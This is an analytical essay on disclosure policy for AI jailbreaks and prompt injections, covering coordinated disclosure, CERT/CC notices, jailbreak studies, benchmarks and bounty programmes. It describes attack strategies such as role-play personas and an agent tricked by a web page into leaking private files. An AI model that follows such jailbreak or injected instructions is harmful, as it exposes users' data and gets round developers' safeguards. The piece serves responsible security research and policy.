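The three differ more in their reasons for publishing than in what they would publish. Bargury thinks formal disclosures should concern an agent's design rather than a specific prompt. Miessler says that he and his colleagues share techniques and categories of attack but keep private any prompt that worked against a customer. Cox objected mainly to libraries of ready-made prompts. She has since published an attack method, without the code, and acknowledged that it was "also an adversarial tool". She explained that she had privately warned the heads of AI security companies for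 more than a year and they had ignored her. If a company ignores private reports, T(private) can be very long, which makes publication easier to justify even when few attackers would have found the flaw on their own.

### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

All three were writing mainly about prompt injection, and Bargury's argument weakens the most when applied to jailbreaks. He wants to warn people so they can protect themselves, but news of a jailbreak gives its potential victims no way to do that. Publicity can still help by pressuring the developer, or by helping a business choose a chatbot that won't embarrass it.

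Public release is also less necessary for informing defenders about jailbreaks of commercial models, because most of the work of defending against them falls to a few developers. By contrast, thousands of companies connect language models to email, documents and payment systems, and each may have made its own design mistakes.

Cox's argument is in some ways stronger for jailbreaks. An injection prompt usually has to suit a particular application, whereas a universal jailbreak of a popular chatbot works for anyone with an account. The worst outcomes of jailbreaks are also more harmful than those of injection prompts. But many jailbreaks produce only rude jokes or information that is easy to find elsewhere, and publishing those doesn't help anyone do harm.

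The shared premise is also less certain for jailbreaks. The proofs that jailbreaks can't be fixed don't show that working prompts are easy to find, and fixes that block a whole class of prompts can make the search much longer. Bargury's warning about a false sense of security still applies when a developer blocks a single wording and announces a fix. A finder can correct that impression by showing that close variants still work, without publishing any of them.

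### What happens after publication

The best evidence on timing comes from software. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare attacks on flaws that finders published immediately with attacks on flaws they first reported privately. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra took this to mean that publication had also made defenders act faster.

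The researchers didn't conclude that either disclosure method was better. The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose each one, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. The result probably makes publishing jailbreaks look better than it is. Publishing a software flaw prompts many separate firms to protect themselves, while a jailbreak of a commercial model needs only one developer to act, and a private report might be enough. On downloaded copies of an open-weight model, publication would make attacks start sooner, with no reason to expect them to end sooner. Publication also accelerated attacks more when people were reporting many flaws at once, which is a reason not to publish in the week of a major model release.

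Evidence on published attack tools is weaker. Miessler compared prompt libraries to Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made attacks on known software flaws, whose release drew the same objections. He had his AI system research whether such tools help defenders more than attackers, using more than 64 AI agents to argue both sides. He reported that the results were mixed but leaned towards defenders. This was a structured debate between language models about existing arguments, which is much weaker evidence than a count of attacks.

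The main study of jailbreak prompts themselves is *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024). They collected 1,405 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. They also identified 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Owiredu-Ashley summarises the main strategies they found as role-play, fictional framing and invented personas.

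Shen and colleagues then tested the prompts on questions from 13 forbidden areas. Five prompts worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Those models came before today's classifiers, so the success rates are out of date, but the study still gives reason to doubt that developers will quickly block every prompt that becomes public.

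The five best prompts were also fewer than one in 250 of those collected, so someone who wanted a working prompt still had to sort through many poor ones. Votes made this easier. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), researchers used votes from the site Jailbreak Chat to simulate which prompts people would choose. They assumed that a novice picks prompt i with a probability proportional to its net votes v,

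P(i) = v(i) / (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(m)),

where m is the number of prompts on the site. An experienced user instead chooses according to how fast each prompt is gaining votes.

In an invented example, three prompts have 900, 90 and 10 net votes. A novice picks the most popular one 90% of the time, so blocking it would stop most novices. If the least popular prompt received nine of the last ten votes, an experienced user would pick that one 90% of the time. The simulation uses assumptions about which prompts people choose rather than observed misuse. It suggests that rankings give attackers useful information beyond the prompts themselves, and that developers should watch prompts that are gaining votes as well as those that are already popular.

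Very little public evidence shows whether people who cause serious harm use published prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that malicious actors are already abusing leading models, and they cite a report about the terrorist group Boko Haram. Such misuse shows that the danger is real but not how much publication contributed, because an offender may have copied a prompt, invented one, or asked a model that didn't refuse. A developer with records of its users' conversations could search them for published templates and report how many abusive accounts had used one, which would be better evidence about s than either side has offered so far.

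### Papers and benchmarks

Academic researchers also publish because their careers depend on it. In a 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, one researcher complained that jailbreak papers had become like ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly better scores. The researcher argued that most of these papers show only that a variation of a known attack succeeds a few percent more often, and urged others not to write another unless it reveals a new kind of weakness, breaks a defence that its designers claim is robust, or examines a new sort of system, such as an agent.

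A stricter standard would also reduce the number of ready-made prompts in circulation. The essayist's colleagues objected that incremental work trains people and may lead to breakthroughs. The essayist largely agreed but still thought people could choose more promising problems. Another objection was that systems are becoming more robust in practice. The essayist agreed but attributed most of the progress to closed products with many components, which outsiders find hard to evaluate.

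Testing variants of an attack against a specific patch is useful to the patch's developer, who needs to know whether it stops the whole class of attacks. Peng and colleagues found that some patches carry over to altered attacks far better than others. The essayist sees very little value in showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. That goes too far, though such tests may not deserve a conference paper and don't require publishing the variants.

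Researchers also disagree about how much success rates mean. The speaker in ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?* argued that studies of worst-case attackers, who find jailbreaks with advanced optimisation methods, had taken up a disproportionate share of the literature, while researchers mostly ignored attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The speaker added that the reported success rate is often an artefact of how researchers measure it. Buyers who see only that rate can't judge how much danger it represents.

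Shared prompts make results easier to compare. If two laboratories test different defences with different attacks, neither can tell whether a better score comes from a stronger defence or a weaker attack. The organisers of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, therefore require people who submit results to release their attack prompts. However, developers can train on public prompts and raise their scores without making their models safer in general.

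Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took the opposite approach. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems. It had already kept attack strings secret and results anonymous in version 0.5 of the benchmark, citing the norms of cybersecurity, as MLCommons explained at the time. For version 1.0 the researchers put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first as written and then altered by known jailbreak techniques. They define a system's "resilience gap" as

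RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack),

where NVR is the share of answers that don't break the benchmark's safety rules. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. This might reflect real robustness, errors by the automated judge, or refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it.

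Maple and colleagues publish each system's overall grade and resilience gap, their scoring rules and the judge's error rates. They withhold the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, but keep the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Under this arrangement, one member organisation has so far checked the attack implementations. Because nobody can take back published results, they judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the average harm they expected.

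This led MLCommons to treat subjects differently. It expects never to publish more than an average across systems for indiscriminate weapons, because a lack of specialist knowledge limits attackers and the worst outcomes would be catastrophic. It examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, but child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can attach reliable margins of error. The judge currently makes too many mistakes for that, so version 1.0 has no results by subject for individual systems.

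Because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, readers can't tell whether a small resilience gap means that the models are robust or that the attacks were weak. The risk of misuse seems a fairly poor reason to withhold techniques that MLCommons took from published papers and community submissions. The risk that developers will train on the test is a better reason, because it applies no matter how well known each technique is.

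Giving vetted outsiders access is a partial solution. Maple and colleagues suggest confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence and timestamped submissions, which would let researchers prove they found a jailbreak first without publishing the prompt. Another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, already restricts access to its data. But whoever grants access can turn critics away, so this works best when someone other than the tested companies decides who gets access.

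### Three invented findings

Suppose someone rewrites an old persona prompt so that a current chatbot tells rude jokes again. The technique has been public since 2022, so describing it helps nobody, and posting the template saves an attacker only a few minutes. In Swire's terms, this is close to the public domain. Users learn little from an announcement, since most already assume that such tricks sometimes work. The developer gains more if it had claimed to block the whole family of prompts, because the new prompt reveals a gap in that fix. The finder should send the developer the exact wording, but whether they also publish it matters little. If the same rewording also produced weapon instructions from a well-defended model, the technique's age would not justify publishing it.

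The second finder has a universal jailbreak that draws useful answers about biological weapons from five companies' models. Each company needs the working template and a private explanation of the technique, and a few trusted evaluators may need to confirm the answers. Hardly anyone else needs the template or the explanation. An early public announcement would warn buyers and governments, but it would also show attackers that finding one jailbreak could give them access to five products. The announcement should therefore at least wait until the companies have had time to respond, and it should leave out anything that would help attackers find the jailbreak.

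Describing the technique later could help developers whom the finder hadn't known to contact. But if each of the five companies independently has an 80% chance of fixing the problem by the publication date, the chance that all of them will have fixed it is about 33%. Copies of any affected open-weight model would stay vulnerable indefinitely. The finder should publish the template only if it no longer works on any model capable of giving dangerous answers, and should never publish the answers. A report of how many questions each model answered, and how completely, would give policymakers most of what they need.

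In the third case, an AI agent can read its owner's private files and open any web address, so a malicious page can make it send the files to a stranger. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar real example. Anthropic had limited the addresses that Claude's web tool could open to prevent this kind of leak, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a loophole in the rules. The weakness was in what the tool allowed, so a fix doesn't have to anticipate every wording an attacker might use.

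Publication should go further here. The company should hear first, because it may be able to fix the flaw quickly. Users can then learn from a full account of the design flaw which connections to switch off, and other companies can use it to check their own agents. A demonstration that leaks an invented password is enough to show that the flaw exists. A collection of prompts that steal real data would teach defenders almost nothing more, and it would save attackers from having to write their own for agents that still have the flaw.

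## The disclosure procedure of computer security, applied to jailbreaks

Someone who reports a jailbreak privately to the affected companies still has to decide how long to wait before publishing it if they do nothing. Computer security has an established procedure for this called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the AI industry to adopt this procedure. Much of it would work for jailbreaks, but it depends on a fix being complete and on everyone being able to tell when it is ready.

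### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the institute as the birthplace of the first such team. The team became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which took reports in private, passed them to software makers and usually waited for a fix before publishing. Critics complained that this practice gave the makers little reason to hurry.

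Some finders turned to full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw without waiting for a fix. The practice spread in the 1990s through mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Supporters argued that users had a right to protect themselves and that embarrassment made companies act. Software makers replied that the lists helped attackers before anyone could install a fix.

The compromise was to report a flaw privately and set a deadline for publishing it. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. It later added 30 days for installing patches, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported. The extra time applies only if the maker fixes the flaw before the deadline,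 according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, allows 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

Under this arrangement, the finder gives up immediate credit, and may lose it altogether if someone else publishes first. The software maker can no longer control the disclosure date or choose never to mention the flaw. Users don't get an early warning, so attackers who already know about the flaw can exploit it for weeks before users learn of it.

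The deadline matters because a maker that faces no publicity can put off a repair indefinitely. Suppose that fixing the flaw in time would cost c, that publication of an unfixed flaw would cost the maker L in lost customers and emergency work, and that the maker thinks the finder will publish with probability q. The maker has a financial reason to meet the deadline if

c < qL.

If a finder has always published on the stated day, q is close to 1. This is an advantage of a fixed rule over bargaining about each case. But the maker can meet the deadline with any patch that satisfies the finder, so a deadline improves the speed of a patch more than its thoroughness.

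In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing its reports much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the company and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that component makers often finish a patch long before the companies using their components pass it on, and that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install the update. Project Zero was still adding reports to its *Reporting Transparency* page in autumn 2026, each with a 90-day deadline. A commentator in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* thought the announcements would put more pressure on manufacturers, but that lasting change would also need stronger regulation.

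Two international standards describe the company's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing the flaw. Neither sets a length for the embargo, the period during which the parties agree to keep a reported flaw from the public.

### The path of an ordinary flaw

In a hypothetical example, a free code library that opens image files has a flaw. A specially made photo causes a buffer overflow, which lets the sender run code on the recipient's computer. Twenty companies include the library in their products.

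The finder sends the maintainers the photo and the affected version numbers. An engineer opens the photo in one of those versions, sees the program crash and traces the crash to a line of code. Finders often prove that an outsider could run code by using the flaw to open the computer's calculator, which is harmless.

The flaw then needs a name that everyone can use. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given flaws identifiers made of a year and a serial number. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. CVE Numbering Authorities are the organisations that assign these identifiers under the programme's rules. According to guidance described in CPO Magazine, companies that expect regular reports should consider becoming one. Broadly, each flaw that a maker can fix independently gets its own identifier.

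Someone also scores the flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, whose arithmetic is simpler than its successor's, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality (c), integrity (i) and availability (a) on the attacked system. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one. If the damage stays within the component under attack, the impact is

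I = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a),

and the score is

6.42 I + E,

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. E measures how easy the attack is. An attacker could use the photo to read files, alter them and crash the machine, so all three losses are high and I is about 0.915. The attacker can send it over the internet without a password, but the victim has to open it, which makes E about 2.84. The score is 8.8. If there is no impact, the score is zero, however easy the attack.

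The CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to use it. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal bodies with a decision framework called SSVC.

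Meanwhile, the maintainers or a coordinator such as CERT/CC privately tell the twenty companies. The maintainers change a few lines of code and check that the photo no longer causes a crash. On the agreed day, everyone publishes the identifier, the score and the patch. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so users have to install the update before an attack reaches them.

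### Reporting and confirming a jailbreak

Someone with a jailbreak may have trouble even reporting it to the company. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies for *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. CERT/CC has often met companies that were unprepared for outside reports, and its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* compares their reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with denial and anger.

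A company may also deny that the jailbreak is a flaw. No maker of a photo viewer wants strangers to run code on its customers' computers, but AI companies disagree about which chemistry questions a chatbot should answer, and may knowingly allow borderline answers to avoid refusing students. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Jailbreaks fit that definition, but the company and the finder can still disagree about what the implicit policy is. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an independent panel to settle such disputes.

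CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording, and lists DeepSeek among the companies affected by both. DeepSeek replied that the first was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's record of company responses therefore marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice reports that it worked on DeepSeek's model.

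Confirming a jailbreak is also less clear-cut, because a prompt may work only some of the time. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears. The developer also needs to know which version of the model the finder used and how they accessed it, because safeguards differ between products. Longpre and Zhu's team compared 12 reporting systems and found that most asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

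CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that CERT/CC reproduced an earlier jailbreak itself. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. CERT/CC saw this several times in a row, which is good evidence that the jailbreak worked but does not give a success rate. A report has to describe the whole product because, as happened here, one safeguard can recognise a prompt without stopping the answer.

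The evidence of a jailbreak can itself be dangerous. A finder can demonstrate a software flaw harmlessly by using it to open the calculator, but jailbreaks have no equivalent, because a prompt that draws out a rude joke may fail on a question about weapons. A finder who tests the dangerous question may get usable instructions, and has to send them to someone who can judge them. For sexual images of children, even possessing the evidence can be a crime. FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and Zhu's team built, therefore asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

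### Numbering and scoring it

CVE identifiers are harder to assign to jailbreaks than to software flaws. The rule of one identifier per independently fixable flaw works when an engineer can point to the faulty lines of code. A developer that retrains a classifier to block one jailbreak may not know which other prompts it will block until it has tested them. Two reports could therefore look like separate jailbreaks at first and later turn out to be the same one. They could also count as one flaw at a company whose retrained classifier blocks both prompts, and as two at a company whose classifier blocks only one.

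A jailbreak identifier is still useful if it refers to a technique rather than exact words, because several companies could then discuss the same technique. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* explores, as a thought experiment, what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. It points to a lack of clear communication between the academics who study these flaws and the people who run the affected systems. A shared catalogue might help. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the CVE programme was ready for them.

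CERT/CC gave each of its two jailbreak notices its own number, but neither lists a CVE identifier. That may change. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers for AI flaws that reach it through FLARE-AI.

CVSS fits jailbreaks worse than CVE does, because CVSS measures damage to the attacked system and the main danger from a jailbreak is to people outside it. Suppose a jailbreak works on a public chatbot without a login, so the attack is as easy as CVSS allows and E is about 3.89. If the chatbot gives the user weapon instructions but exposes nobody's data, changes no files and keeps running, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all zero, and so is the score. An assessor could call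 the failed safeguard a low loss of integrity, which raises the score to 5.3, but the same reasoning gives the same score to a jailbreak that only produces rude jokes. A group of AI companies has begun drafting a separate severity scale for jailbreaks.

CERT/CC described two jailbreaks that affected several companies as "of low severity on their own", but warned that attackers could use them to get help with weapons, phishing emails and malware. Both statements may be reasonable, but they measure different things, and a company deciding how fast to respond needs to know which one applies.

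### Telling every affected company

When a shared library has a flaw, its maintainers can look for products that contain the code. A jailbreak may work on several models with no code in common, so someone has to test each one. McIlvenny said that a person who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check other companies' products, and reports often go to a single company. *Policy Pulse* made the same point about a universal jailbreak in May 2026, calling such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

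Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A finder who wants to warn every developer therefore has to fill in several forms, which had between seven and 53 fields in their survey. FLARE-AI lets a finder write one report and choose which developers, agencies and databases receive it. Longpre and Appel proposed a central body that would route reports, set the embargo for sensitive flaws and consider requests to extend it.

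Companies under a shared embargo can get unequal time to respond, as they did in CERT/CC's multi-company case. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. That gave the first five 50 days and X 17. CERT/CC reported that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but its list included a statement from only one of the seven, DeepSeek. The notice also named Microsoft's Copilot as affected, although Microsoft was not on the list of companies notified.

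Telling more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If a finder tells eight companies and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%. An attacker who gets a leaked description of a software flaw often still has to work out how to exploit it, but one who gets a leaked jailbreak template may only need to paste it. Coordinators can reduce the risk of a leak by sending the full prompt only to companies whose models it affects, but they have to test the models first.

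### Fixing it and knowing that it worked

The developer of a hosted model has a clear advantage at the repair stage because it doesn't have to wait for other companies and their users to install a fix. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time, combined conventional software flaws with hijacking of the agent. The case therefore shows how quickly a finished fix can reach users, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can stop a jailbreak.

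Project Zero's extra 30 days for installation would therefore be unnecessary for most hosted models. Some businesses may still need time, though. CERT/CC warns that an AI system can be hard to update if it depends on a particular version of someone else's model.

Judging when the repair is complete is much harder. CERT/CC told OpenAI about the ChatGPT jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published its notice 45 days later, saying that OpenAI had "mitigated this vulnerability". It quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who thanked the finder and said that the company was constantly making its models more robust, but who didn't say what had changed or how often the jailbreak still worked. Elsewhere in the notice, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown". In its guide to common challenges, CERT/CC acknowledges that it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability means for AI.

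Customers can't easily check whether a jailbreak has been fixed, either. A person with the photo viewer can compare its version number with the advisory. A chatbot's safeguards can change without any visible version number, and a jailbreak that failed yesterday may work again after the company releases a new model. So someone has to test the prompt again, which is one reason for an independent coordinator to keep it after the case closes.

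### Why software's conclusions may not transfer

The software procedure reflects a judgement that publication usually improves security in the end. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against adopting that judgement. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could produce convincing text, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two critics, Brown University students who had reproduced the model, also drew on computer security, pointing out that delays for software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several.

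Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing software flaws often helps defenders because makers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch fully removes the flaw and spreads easily. Attackers would also have a good chance of finding the flaw without publication. Where these conditions fail, publication can do more harm than good. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and admitted that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. He was following the customs of computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

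To Shevlane and Dafoe, much AI misuse seemed closer to flaws in locks than to flaws in software, because it is harder to patch. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and engineers cannot patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Tools that detect AI-generated speech might help, but they could require monitoring private calls and could raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

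Their paper concerned research that people could use to build harmful AI tools, not prompts that get past a company's safeguards. A jailbreak has something in common with both of their cases. The developer can repair its own product, as a software maker can, but no patch can protect the victims of a chemical attack that a jailbreak helped someone carry out. Of the four conditions, easy delivery holds better for a hosted model than for most software, and a quick response is often possible, but a complete repair usually isn't. Whether attackers would find the jailbreak themselves depends on the jailbreak, so their argument supports neither a general rule of publishing nor one of secrecy.

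Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps people most if they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A working jailbreak template widens that zone to include almost anyone who can type. A description of the technique helps a smaller group of people who can turn the idea into a prompt but wouldn't have thought of it.

They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasons that way, everything gets published. They advised researchers to ask instead which decision the whole field should adopt. This is a good reply to a researcher with a new technique who says one more attack adds little risk. It is less convincing for a technique that has been public for years, because nobody can withdraw what is already online.

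### What an embargo is for when the fix is partial

It makes sense to end an embargo on a software flaw once the patch is ready and users have had time to install it. If a jailbreak will never be completely fixed, an embargo lasting until a complete fix would never end. A time-limited embargo can still be worthwhile if it lets the developer make the jailbreak much less useful before it is published.

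Suppose a template works on half of all tries before the repair and on 5% afterwards. A reader who gives up after five tries has about a 97% chance of success if the finder publishes early, and about 23% if the finder waits. A reader who makes 50 tries will almost certainly succeed if the finder publishes early, and still has about a 92% chance if the finder waits. Waiting protects against casual misuse much more than against persistent attackers, unless the company also closes their accounts. If the repair doesn't change the success rate, the embargo mostly postpones the harm, though the company may have retired the model by then.

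One possible rule is a fixed deadline, such as 90 days. The finder and the developer then don't have to agree on what counts as fixed, and the developer can't delay forever. But 90 days is long for a classifier update that takes ten days and may be short for a new system of safeguards. A deadline also encourages the developer to block only the reported wording and call the problem fixed, since that is the fastest way to meet it. The finder should test variants of the prompt before accepting that claim.

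A fixed deadline works worst for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A developer responds to the threat of publication only if it believes the threat, and a responsible finder wouldn't post a template for biological weapon instructions because a company had missed a date. In the earlier formula, L may be enormous, but q is close to zero, so the deadline gives the developer little financial reason to hurry.

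The finder could instead wait for a class fix. This serves the embargo's purpose better, because readers would then have trouble adapting the published prompt. The parties would need to agree on a test in advance. They might require that the reported prompt and a set of variants the developer has never seen each succeed less than 1% of the time, without a large rise in refusals of harmless requests. Someone other than the developer should run the test. But the developer would still control the pace, and if several companies are affected, publication would have to wait for the slowest one.

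Researchers can also publish the technique and keep the prompt private. CERT/CC did roughly this in both notices, describing how each jailbreak worked without printing a complete prompt. Other developers, including those nobody had thought to notify, could then test their own models. Withholding the prompt protects little if the technique is a simple story, because a description is then almost as useful as the prompt. It may protect more if finding the prompt took a long automated search, since a reader may still have to do most of that work.

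For dangerous jailbreaks, combining these rules seems better than using any one alone. Soon after reporting, the finder could publish the company, the product, the date and the deadline, as Project Zero now does. Attackers would learn little from this, since they already assume that most models have some jailbreak. At the deadline, the finder could publish how often the jailbreak worked before and after the repair, and whether the company had responded. The finder could publish the technique after a fix for the whole class of jailbreaks, but keep the prompt private.

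A finder can carry out that threat without helping anyone build a weapon, so the developer has reason to believe it. Outsiders couldn't check the published rates, so someone with access to the prompt would need to confirm them. CERT/CC has shown that it can reproduce a jailbreak, but it would also have to measure a success rate and, for weapons, find experts to judge the answers.

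## Where jailbreaks can be reported and on what terms

In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks, but only universal ones that concern biology, and only if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement. Most other jailbreaks can be reported only by e-mail or through a feedback button, if at all.

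### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March, offers up to $35,000. Anthropic has also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, after one such jailbreak reportedly led the US government to cut off access to the model. The cyber programme's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, are much looser.

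| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top payment | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing a jailbreak | The agreement covers it | Only with consent, even after a fix | Once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |

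For the full reward, OpenAI's April terms, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, require a single prompt to draw successful answers to all five of the company's questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. A prompt that worked on each question 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five in a single run only about 33% of the time, although an attacker using it could expect four answers out of five on average. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion.

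Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It gives accepted participants its test questions and free access to its latest model with the live classifiers in place, so they don't have to buy access or risk their own accounts.

Whether the money is enough depends on the cost of the search and on the company's grading. If finding a universal jailbreak costs C dollars on average, the reward is B, and the company accepts the result with probability g, a finder can expect to profit only if

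gB > C.

FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000. At $14,000, the finder would need at least a 28% chance of winning OpenAI's full reward, or a 40% chance of winning Anthropic's, to break even. At $50,000, neither bounty would be worth pursuing for the money alone. These figures are rough because FAR.AI defines "universal" differently from both companies and Anthropic's free access lowers the cost. A finder who can't see the grading rubric also can't estimate their chance of winning very well.

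Most participants earn nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in Anthropic's public contest of early 2025 and that four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $162 per participant.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms mention only biology. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons can therefore claim a reward only if it also works on the biology questions, which universal jailbreaks often do and narrow ones don't. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty, from July 2025, included chemistry. It had ten questions and paid up to $25,000.

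### Reporting outside the bounties

Both companies also run bounties for ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised these rewards in November. The $172,000 maximum is more than three times what OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak, but it applies only to an exceptional critical flaw and includes every bonus. The base reward for an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT goes up to $30,000, which is less than the jailbreak reward.

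OpenAI has a third programme, for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. At its launch in March, OpenAI (2026) said that jailbreaks were out of scope. The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, as long as they work at least half the time. It may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. According to SecurityWeek, the rules cover design flaws that let people bypass protections against abuse, a description that seems to fit some jailbreaks. A finder might have to submit a jailbreak to learn whether it is in scope.

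Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, but the rules of May 2026 give an e-mail address where anyone can report them. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. The rules offer no payment for these reports and give no response time. The company had published a similar address in 2024, when it announced an early version of its jailbreak bounty.

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), like Google, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The two also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. The thumbs-down button lets a user label an answer unsafe, but the user gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. A form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to explain the method that produced the answer, which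 an engineer would need to fix the whole class of jailbreaks.

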